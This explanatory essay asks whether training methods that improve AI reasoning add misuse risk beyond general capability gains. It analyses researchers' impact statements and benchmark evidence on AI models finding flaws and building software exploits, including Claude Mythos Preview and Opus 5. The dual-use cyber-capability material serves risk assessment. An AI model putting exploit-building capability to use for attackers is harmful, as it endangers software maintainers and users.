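# Whether training methods that improve AI reasoning add misuse risk beyond general capability gains

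## Training methods, misuse and the two meanings of added risk

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. A training method is a procedure for adjusting weights that people can apply to many models. Since early 2025, researchers have published many methods for improving reasoning, the ability to work through a mathematics or programming problem in steps before answering. Several need very little data.

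Better reasoning also makes AI more useful to people who want to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems able to write working code also help create malware. Researchers who publish a reasoning method sometimes argue that it adds no risk beyond what general progress in AI brings. Whether they are right depends on the method and on what "adds risk" means, since the phrase has two meanings that are easily confused.

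### How post-training works

During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, such as following instructions, declining some requests and reasoning at length. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A small university group can also devise and test a post-training method, so these methods are a reasonable place to look for new risk.

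In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The usual checks include automated tests for code and exact matches for numerical answers (Wu, Tu and colleagues, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025). An older technique rewards outputs that people prefer. RLVR needs no such human feedback (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), so it is cheap to run at scale.

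One round goes roughly like this. The model receives a problem and writes, say, eight separate attempts. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then scores each attempt against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

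Researchers disagree about whether many such rounds give a model new abilities or make its existing ones more reliable. When the original model gets as many attempts as the RLVR version, the gap between the two often shrinks, which suggests that training mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. But some longer training runs have reached solutions that sampling from the original model did not. Wu and colleagues consider RLVR effective but the reported reasoning gains provisional, because many comparisons give the trained model more attempts. The dispute matters less for misuse, because someone who pays for every attempt benefits if a model succeeds nearly every time instead of one time in fifty, even if training added no new ability.

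Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. In the basic version, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, which several large developers now use, the student writes its own attempt, and training moves its probabilities for each next piece of text towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets a correction at every step, whereas RLVR gives it one score at the end. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly push the best models further. However, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose developers keep the weights private.

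### How little data is enough

Data efficiency is how little training data a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Two papers from early 2025, LIMO and s1, drew attention to it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts the s1 experiment, which trained an existing model on 1,000 selected questions with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and using the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement. The proposed explanation is that the pre-trained model already had the latent ability and the examples drew it out. By October 2026, training on fewer than 1,000 examples had become common. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites several successes with datasets of that size and an extreme case with ten examples.

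Newer work has used even fewer training problems. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small student model that averaged 42.4% on six mathematics benchmarks before distillation. Distillation on about 17,000 problems raised the average to 53.7%, while using only eight hard problems raised it to 53.6%.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on a single problem. After 300 updates, the student had made 87% of the gain it made with the full dataset. This fell to 72% after 1,000 updates because the full-data run kept improving. Training on sixteen varied problems matched training on the full dataset. A single example also closed 73% of the gap to the teacher in code generation and 64% in tool use. They attribute this to the student learning from every intermediate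 point in its attempts, since many attempts at one problem pass through most of the situations that a large dataset would produce.

Training a model to reason well still takes considerable computation, even when it takes little data. Each update in that experiment used 64 attempts, so 300 updates meant about 19,000 attempts at the same problem, and the student also needed a better model to learn from. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that a method can need fewer examples without needing fewer updates. Its model did 12 to 26 percentage points better after seeing 400 worked solutions 128 times each than after seeing 51,200 solutions once, with the same number of updates in both cases.

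The gains can also be small. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to three carefully chosen problems in sequence and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on two benchmarks from 78.71 to 80.16. With one randomly chosen problem, the average over four benchmarks rose only from 53.23 to 53.31. Tiny datasets seem to help most when they are used for distillation from a good teacher.

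### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Attacking software is the harmful use that comes up most often in this debate. An attacker needs two skills: vulnerability discovery, which is finding a flaw in software that someone could abuse, and exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack.

The ability to find software flaws and the ability to exploit them need not improve together. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. The review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. The evidence on discovery was less clear. The number of serious flaws that participating organisations reported rose steeply after the release, but so did spending on the search,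 and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Anthropic researchers made the same distinction in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), writing that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

Finding flaws and developing exploits are both dual-use skills, useful for defense and attack. A program's maintainer can repair a flaw that an intruder would use to break in. Defenders also build exploits, to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and to decide which repairs are urgent. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it was so good at building exploits. Anthropic says that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Still, attackers need exploits more than defenders do, since a defender can often stop once the flaw is found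 and fixed. A jump in exploit development alone is therefore probably worse than an equal jump in discovery.

### A method is not a model

Much of the vocabulary of AI safety applies to models but not to training methods, which have no users or refusals of their own. A model refuses some requests, and a developer who hosts it can watch how people use it and shut off access. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present HIVE, a method designed to pick the problems most worth training on at each moment. They tested it on seven models from three families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and cut total training time by a factor of up to 2.3. Those models may differ widely in what they will help with, but HIVE is the same procedure for all of them.

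Nobody can measure a training method's misuse risk directly. Evaluators can only test a particular model trained with the method on particular data, and the result depends on all three. Finding that a small mathematics model is harmless is therefore weak evidence about what the method would do with a larger model and other problems.

Methods also reach the public in several forms. If only a paper is published, readers have to implement the method themselves, find a model and data, and pay for the computation. Published code saves them the implementation, and published data, such as the 1,000 questions and solutions of s1, saves them from having to find their own. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from a training run, so releasing one means releasing a model. HIVE comes with code but no checkpoints, while *LEAD* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning without losing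 accuracy, comes with both. *BFS-PO* (2026) offers neither a dataset nor a model, "just a procedure", and for that reason marks a checklist question about safeguards as not applicable.

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, modify and run, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A paper describing a training method is just as hard to recall, but its readers have to do more work to get a capable model. That work gives some protection against misuse, though less when the method is designed to save work.

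### Two comparisons behind one phrase

"General capability" here means the common factor behind a model's scores on many unrelated benchmarks. Training on one kind of task can improve performance on quite different ones. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 text-based game tasks. This improved its performance on a separate set of reasoning problems more than training on mathematics or code did.

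Suppose then that a new method raises a model's general capability. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model, compared with what they could do without it. Let $H_0$ be the uplift the model gives to someone with a harmful aim before the training, and $H_1$ the uplift afterwards. Let $H_{\text{ref}}$ be the uplift from a comparison model that made an equal general gain by another road, such as longer pre-training. The change splits into two parts:

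$$H_1 - H_0 = (H_{\text{ref}} - H_0) + (H_1 - H_{\text{ref}})$$

If uplift is used as a proxy for risk, the first bracket is the shared risk, meaning the misuse risk that an equal gain in general capability would bring from any source. The second bracket is the distinct risk, meaning the misuse risk that the method adds beyond that. In one meaning of the phrase, a method "adds risk beyond general capability gains" when its distinct risk is greater than zero. The distinct risk could also be negative, for example if the method improved mathematical ability but not attack skills. $H_{\text{ref}}$ is hard to estimate because doing so requires finding or building a comparison model and measuring general capability broadly, and most papers on reasoning methods report little beyond mathematics scores.

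Added risk can also mean that publishing a method makes the world more dangerous than it would have been if the researchers had kept the method to themselves. This is close to what policy researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds compared with what people can already do using existing models and tools. It depends on what substitutes exist (other models, methods or tools that give an actor a comparable capability), who can use the method, and how soon somebody else would have published something similar. The equation above leaves out these factors because it compares models without accounting for who has them.

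The two meanings of added risk can give very different answers, as an invented example shows. Two methods each raise a model's general score by ten points, and an ordinary gain of that size raises its score on a security test by six. Method A raises the security score by six, so it has no distinct risk. But publishing it made the world more dangerous, because it needs only 200 problems and one rented chip. Every earlier way to make a model that strong needed a company's data centre, so hundreds of groups can now build a model they previously could not build or download. Method B raises the security score by twelve, so half of its effect is distinct risk. Publishing it changed very little, however, because it needs a data centre and anyone can already download a free model that does better on the same test.

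A researcher who says "our method only brings the risk of general progress" has at best answered whether the method adds a distinct risk. "Somebody would have done it anyway" is a claim about publication, and it needs evidence about substitutes and timing, which benchmark scores don't provide.

### Five routes to added risk

A method could add misuse risk in at least five ways:

1. General capability can carry over, so that a model which reasons better about mathematics or games also becomes better at harmful tasks that nobody trained it on.
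2. Someone can use the method directly on harmful tasks, by swapping the mathematics problems for problems from the harmful field.
3. Access can widen, because a method that needs less data, computation or skill lets more people produce a capable model.
4. Refusals can weaken, if the training leaves a model more willing to help with requests that it used to decline.
5. A capability can arrive earlier than it otherwise would have, which gives defenders less time to prepare.

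Carry-over is shared risk unless the training improves performance on harmful tasks more than on other tasks. An evaluator comparing two models can detect distinct risk from direct use and weaker refusals, but not from wider access or earlier arrival, because testing a model doesn't measure how many people have a capable model or when they first got one.

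## What authors of reasoning methods say about misuse

Researchers who publish a reasoning method usually assess its misuse risk themselves, in a paragraph or two near the end of the paper. Five such statements from 2025 and 2026 range from "no specific harm" to a plain warning about exploits. They are only examples, so they can't show how common each answer is. At least two of the five groups had to follow a rule set by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and that rule explains much of what authors leave out.

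### The "direct path" rule

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to write a statement of broader impact. A year later it moved the topic into a checklist that authors attach to the paper. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) includes the checklist's guidance along with its answers. The question on impact is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and should explain any answer other than yes.

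NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application, and it asks authors to point out a negative application only if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, authors who improve the quality of generative models may fairly mention that people could use them to make deepfakes, but those who invent "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

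The exemption is sensible for work such as a better optimiser. Almost everyone who trains a network could use it, any harm depends on what other people later train, and the same warning would apply equally to every other optimiser.

But "faster" training is also cheaper, so more people can afford to train a given model, and they can do it sooner. Wider access and earlier arrival are two of the five routes to added risk. The rule therefore excuses researchers from discussing some of the harms that publishing a general method could most plausibly cause. The same guidance even lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as a possible way to mitigate harm.

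Reasoning methods fall somewhere between NeurIPS's two examples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described earlier, is a good test case. It scores each attempt against its group, and in form it is about as generic as an optimiser, since it needs only a problem, several attempts and a way to score them. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used it to train three small models on school mathematics, on science questions and on code, then tested them on other benchmarks. The trained models beat their originals in about 80% of comparisons after training on mathematics, 39% after science questions, and 17 out of 36 after code. One model's first-attempt success on competitive programming problems rose from 0.76% to 2.60%.

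The exemption covers this work if it is judged by its form, but judged by its experiments, it looks more like the improved generative model, because writing working programs is part of writing attacks. The guidance doesn't define "direct" or "generic", so authors choose how to describe their work. When authors present coding gains as an achievement, it seems fairer to treat those gains as a reason to discuss misuse. Still, a model that solves 2.6% of such coding problems is far from being able to build an exploit.

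### Five answers

Wu and colleagues, who developed the problem-selection method HIVE, foresee no specific negative impacts "beyond the general risks associated with stronger LLM capabilities".

HIVE's main effect, however, is to shorten training. For one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it cut training on eight chips from 198 hours to 86, while average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.7%. The obvious risk is therefore that more people can afford the training, but Wu and colleagues mention access only as a benefit to research groups with few resources. Their conclusion may still be right for a reason they don't give, which is that HIVE cut training time by only about a quarter compared with GRESO, an earlier selection method that took 112 hours for the same run.

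Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, also identify no direct ethical concern with their method, ICT, which restricts most RLVR updates to the tenth of the text where the model's predictions are most distinctive. They reason that ICT introduces no new data sources, no surveillance capability and no function specific to a harmful field. But they warn that stronger reasoning models "can be dual-use" and could assist with undesirable activities if deployed without safeguards. For sensitive settings, they advise safety evaluations, monitoring for misuse and access controls.

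The warning fits Feng and colleagues' results. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone also raised its score on graduate-level science questions, from 31.6% to 33.8%, and they present this spread to other fields as a strength of the method. Their advice to monitor for misuse is weaker, because it suits a company that hosts a model for other people. Feng and colleagues also promise to publish their code, and anyone who uses it to train a model for a harmful purpose will run the model themselves and have no reason to monitor their own misuse.

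Luo and colleagues compare the risk of their distillation method, CARD, with that of existing distillation methods, which is the comparison needed to judge marginal risk. A teacher model's solutions often contain dead ends, so CARD trains a second model to rewrite them more cleanly before the student model learns from them. Luo and colleagues grant that more efficient distillation could make capable models easier to deploy "in unintended settings", but they call the additional risk "limited" because CARD builds on existing models and datasets and they release no new high-risk model.

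That reason covers only part of the question. It means that nobody can download a dangerous model from them, but it leaves open how much more a reader could achieve with CARD's published code than with older methods. For harmless tasks, their own results give an idea:

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter student | Mathematics average | General-knowledge average |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 48.7% | 70.0% |
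| Ordinary distillation | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| Dead-end solutions swapped for a small model's | 51.5% | 70.5% |
| CARD | 54.2% | 71.1% |

CARD beat ordinary distillation by nearly 15 points on general knowledge, mostly because ordinary distillation had damaged the model. The simple swap also avoided all of that damage. CARD's advantage over the best alternative in the table is about two and a half points in mathematics and less than one in general knowledge. That advantage seems fairly described as "limited", though the gap on harmful tasks could be different.

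Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) give the longest list of dangers in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*. Their list includes deliberate damage by bad actors, misinformation, concentrated power and human obsolescence. They argue that most of these risks depend on how capable and widespread the most powerful models are. They conclude that work on small models therefore adds little risk, except perhaps by making capabilities available to more people, and they hope the benefits of wider access will offset this.

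In their experiments, a model is trained to repair faulty Python programs by issuing short editing commands rather than reasoning in prose, and it sees test results after each edit. With this training, a 1-billion-parameter model repaired 7.8% of programs at the first attempt, compared with 1.3% when the original model answered directly. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 6.9% to 13.8%, but an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 33.4% to 21.7%. A technique that helps weak models but hurts a stronger one is unlikely to advance the most powerful systems, although these results cover only one task and one family of models.

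The exception they allow for, wider access, is harder to dismiss, because their smallest model needs only 16 gigabytes of graphics memory to train, which some gaming cards have. The repair experiments can't show whether wider access does more good than harm, since that depends on who uses it and for what.

Of the five groups, only Ghosh and colleagues name an attack on software. They write that lower hardware requirements make it cheaper for malicious actors to create specialised agents for phishing, "automated exploit generation" or mass-produced misinformation. This is a warning about exploit development, in the terms used earlier, and none of the five groups mentions vulnerability discovery. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the main benefit to the same cause, since cheaper training also lets universities and startups build reasoning models without large clusters of chips.

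The paper's warning is frank, but the paper did little to make such training cheap, since GRPO and free software for running it already existed. It mostly adds know-how. Standard GRPO training lowered one model's first-attempt success rate on introductory programming problems from 8.8% to 6.3%. When the researchers limited which weights the training could change and increased the reward for correct code, the rate reached 11.8%. A reader who follows this guidance may avoid a failed run and so need a little less skill than before.

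The method is too similar to HIVE's to explain why one group named exploits and the other foresaw nothing specific. Both groups worked with GRPO, ran their main experiments on eight chips of the same type and looked for ways to get more out of a limited budget. I suspect they had different ideas of what an impact statement is for.

### Assertion in both directions

None of the five groups supports its statement with a misuse evaluation. Ghosh and colleagues offer no more evidence for their warning than Wu and colleagues do for their reassurance. The main results come from benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, ordinary programming and software tool use. These scores give some indication of general capability, but they don't measure how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities.

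In their statements, the groups also don't consider whether their training makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, or whether publication makes a capability available sooner. The first omission is odd in HIVE's case, because four of its authors had already published a method, in 2025, for preserving a model's safety during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), and they cite that work in the HIVE paper. They may have thought that the problem didn't arise for RLVR on mathematics, but their statement doesn't indicate whether they did.

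Direct use also gets little attention. Feng and colleagues are reassured that ICT contains no function specific to a harmful field. But nearly every general training method could meet that standard, because in direct use someone else supplies the harmful problems. Ghosh and colleagues come closest to addressing direct use when they mention "specialized agents", but they don't say how well their training would produce one.

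### The case for short statements

Authors have decent reasons to write little about misuse. Most of them specialize in training, and judging whether a model would help an attacker takes security expertise and suitable tests. Their experiments often contain nothing relevant. For example, in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blend the weights of a verbose reasoning model with those of the model it came from. At the smaller of two scales, the blend's answers were 60% shorter on average and slightly more accurate. They used 64 school mathematics problems to choose a key setting and tested the blend on six mathematics benchmarks. These results don't show whether the method changes what a model can do in security.

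Cost is another obstacle to studying misuse. Wu and colleagues say they did not report error bars because repeating their main training runs was too expensive. Researchers who can't afford those repeat runs are unlikely to pay for a study of misuse.

This argument has limits, because testing a finished model usually takes less compute than training it. Luo and colleagues report that a typical CARD run took 52 hours on eight chips. Evaluation on eight benchmarks took 12 of those hours, an average of an hour and a half each. A realistic security test would need more preparation than a set of mathematics questions, but a basic check of refusals might not.

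A quick test could also mislead. Many of these models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and they might score near zero on a hard security benchmark both before and after training. Researchers could then truthfully report no increase in attack skill, but reporting nothing would be better, because a careless reader would take the result as evidence about the method when it showed only that the model was too weak for the test.

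If every paper on a general method warned that criminals might use it, readers would soon skip the warning. NeurIPS's exemption avoids this, so a warning can stand out when authors do see a direct path to misuse.

I think these arguments justify brief statements about misuse, but not confident ones. "We have not tested this" is as short as "we do not foresee specific harms", and more accurate. Ghosh and colleagues needed only one sentence to say what gets cheaper, for whom and for which attacks.

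Peer review may encourage the vaguer wording. NeurIPS promises in its guidance on limitations that it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty, but it makes no such promise in its guidance on broader impacts. Authors therefore can't be sure how a reviewer will react if they name a serious harm, and they risk little by saying they foresee nothing specific.

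## Whether better general reasoning brings better vulnerability discovery

Researchers who say their training method adds no risk beyond that of general progress assume that skill at finding and exploiting software flaws rises with general capability, and by about the same amount whatever produced the gain. Anyone with a measure of general capability, a measure of security skill and enough models to compare can test this assumption.

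Evidence from 2026 gives good reason to think that security skill rises with general capability, since models have become much better at security even where their developer says it avoided security training. There is less reason to think that equal gains in general capability always bring equal gains in security skill. Two Anthropic models with nearly identical general scores find flaws about equally often, but one is far better at building exploits.

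### How many benchmarks become one score

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a general capability score summarises that tendency. To calculate one, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used principal component analysis, a standard way of boiling many measurements down to a few. They started from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Then they found the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most. The capability score of model $i$ is

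$$G_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had been through pre-training only. The general factor is therefore large, but it leaves more than a fifth of the variance unexplained even for base models. The remainder contains noise and each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, which would include any distinct effect of a training method on security skill.

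Ren and colleagues tested whether supposed safety benchmarks actually measure general capability. They ranked chat models by capability and by each safety score, then calculated how closely the rankings agreed, treating correlations below 40% as low. MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality that people used to measure alignment, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was hardly distinct from them.

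The same calculation works for a security benchmark, and it is worth doing because Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. That difficulty is a problem for impact statements that argue from the nature of a method, such as Feng and colleagues' point that their method has no function specific to a harmful field.

However, their study is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current models. The models it covers are several generations old, and none of the 12 benchmarks tests programming, which is probably the general skill closest to security work.

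Ordinary principal component analysis also needs every model to have taken every benchmark. That is impractical over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop reporting them. Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. The core of it is a formula that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives as

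$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one ten points above it should score 88%. The fitting procedure adjusts the values to bring these predictions as close as possible to the real scores.

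The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI. When the index was launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that models could handle, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

A specialised model can score low on the index but be very good in its own field. So when a paper on a reasoning method reports a large gain on six mathematics benchmarks, the model's general capability may have risen only slightly. It may even have fallen, as when ordinary distillation made Luo and colleagues' model better at mathematics but damaged its general knowledge.

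### Comparing a security score with its prediction

Given general scores $G$ and security scores $S$ for many models, one can fit a straight line and see how far each model falls from it:

$$\hat{S} = a + bG, \qquad e = S - \hat{S}$$

The slope $b$ is the usual gain in security score for each extra point of general capability. The residual $e$ is the part of a model's security score that its general capability doesn't predict, so it is the natural place to look for distinct risk.

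As an invented example, suppose the line is $\hat{S} = -190 + 1.5G$, with $S$ in per cent. Two groups train the same base model, one on mathematics and the other on repairing programs, and both raise its general score from 140 to 150.

| Model | General score | Predicted security score | Actual security score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 140 | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| After mathematics training | 150 | 35% | 29% | −6 |
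| After program-repair training | 150 | 35% | 44% | +9 |

The base model was already two points above the line, and neither group caused that, so we compare the change in the residual. This change is −8 for mathematics training and +7 for program-repair training. In the earlier equation, these are the methods' distinct risks, and each method also adds 15 points of shared risk. Both methods made the model better at security, so a simple before-and-after test would make both look risky. A paper that reported only the general score would make them look equally risky.

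Whether +7 is worth worrying about depends on how much ordinary models differ from the line. If they are typically five points off, a single training run at +7 could easily be due to chance.

A less obvious weakness is that the line also reflects how companies have built models so far. If developers of stronger models have also tended to do more security training, the fitted slope would already include the effect of that training, and the test would count it as shared risk. A small residual therefore doesn't prove that better general reasoning caused the gains in vulnerability discovery.

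Straight lines also fit badly when a task needs many steps in a row. If an exploit takes ten steps and allows no retries, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in about 3% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 35%. A steady general improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump in exploit development, which would appear as a large residual from a straight-line fit. For this reason alone, dramatic security results are weak evidence of special training. Vulnerability discovery should be less prone to such jumps where noticing one suspicious piece of code is enough.

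### What training in one field does in others

Controlled studies of carry-over train one model on one subject and test it on others, which avoids comparing models that differ in many ways. The small studies described earlier give mixed results. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, mathematics training usually helped models on other benchmarks, but science training usually didn't. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found games more useful for reasoning than mathematics or code.

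If carry-over differs this much between harmless subjects, there is no good reason to expect a given improvement in mathematics to bring a fixed improvement in security. These studies can't show how large the security improvement would be either, since they use small models and their published gains are in other subjects. Evidence on security itself has to come from the large commercial models, where the tests are much better but the training is mostly secret.

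### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The debate over whether better reasoning improves vulnerability discovery has been most active around Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributed the model's security capabilities to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Agentic coding means carrying out long programming tasks with tools and little supervision. Anthropic has also said that it did not explicitly train the model for these capabilities. On this account, the added risk comes with general gains in coding and reasoning, and any developer that reaches the same level should expect something similar.

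Another possible explanation is that the company did train the model directly on security tasks. These tasks suit RLVR because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, and a company that already trains models to write software has most of the infrastructure it needs. The main evidence for this explanation is that the model's gains were very large in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, whereas larger-scale pre-training usually improves everything a little.

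Neither side has decisive evidence. Anthropic knows what it trained on and outsiders don't, so its denial should count for more than a guess based on benchmark scores. But it may still not know which part of the training produced a particular skill. The high coding scores it cites are weak evidence, because a model with extensive security training would probably also code well. The uneven gains are weak evidence too, because success on long tasks can rise sharply.

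No one seriously disputes that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws that developers had already repaired, it built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs, it reached the highest level of control for 21 flaws. No other model reached that level for any flaw with the same setup. All the models could trigger the flaws they were given, but they differed in how far they could develop them into exploits.

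Discovery is harder to judge. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report by the policy research group IAPS, describes finding unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI is less sure because of the rise in spending mentioned earlier. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for searching for them.

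The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. One would expect this result if the earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find there, though curl is a single project and an unusually well-inspected one.

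The security startup AISLE went further than other skeptics, reporting that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The newsletter writer thezvi objects in *Claude Mythos #2* that AISLE first isolated the relevant code, and that most of the small models raised so many false alarms that they would have been useless for a wide search. This objection seems right, because recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a large program.

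Anthropic's own tests, which thezvi also quotes, offer a better comparison. Anthropic ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause on five levels. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and only one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and took full control of ten programs. Mythos Preview found a little more than twice as many crashes per run but cost about five times as much to use. Several runs of the cheaper model might have found as many crashes, though repeated runs would partly find the same ones. Extra runs seem much less likely to make up the difference in taking full control of programs, since Opus 4.6 never came close to doing so.

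These results fit Epoch AI's reading better than that of IAPS. They also fit both explanations of the cause.

### Seven months ahead of which trend

Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in exploit development (90% interval 3 to 13 months) comes from a security-only index. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits, using much the same method as for the general index. It then fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was estimated to be about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

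The seven months measure distance from a trend over time, which is not the same as the residual. A model that was seven months ahead in everything would be seven months ahead in security too, with no residual. Mythos Preview was also ahead in other areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and Anthropic later measured models of this class as above the historical trend in general capability. Some of the seven months is therefore shared risk.

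The difference between a model's security index and its general index, which Epoch AI puts on a comparable scale, matches the residual more closely. A model that scores 160 on a specialised index and 155 on the general one performs in that field like a typical model with a general score of 160. The general index contains almost no security benchmarks, so the comparison isn't circular.

But this comparison can only show one-off jumps, because Epoch AI scales its specialised indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If every developer began training on security tasks at the same time, security skill could improve faster than general capability in all their models, and the indices would still rise together.

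In Epoch AI's data, an early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through its development, was about as good at security as GPT-5.5, while the version that partner organisations received in April was much stronger. Some of the confusion over whether the model was special came from people testing the early version. Since both are versions of one model, the gap presumably came from further training, which makes size a less complete explanation. That training could still have been general. The residual test would help settle this, but it cannot be applied to the early version, which has a score on the security index but not on the general one.

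Independent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirm the jump but also don't identify its cause. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, and describes the model as a step up in a field where performance was already rising rapidly. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version on two simulated computer networks. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The larger gain on long attacks than on short puzzles is consistent with a general improvement in reliability, because gains at each step compound, but security training could produce the same pattern.

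### Two models with the same general score

A more informative comparison became possible in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training either Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Opus 5 was still substantially better at security, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general capability.

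Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
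| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

OSS-Fuzz is the only one of these tests that involves much discovery. The model gets a starting point in an open-source program and has to find a flaw without hints, then exploit it as far as it can. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that an earlier model found and has to turn one into a working exploit against a version of the browser that lacks some of its usual defenses.

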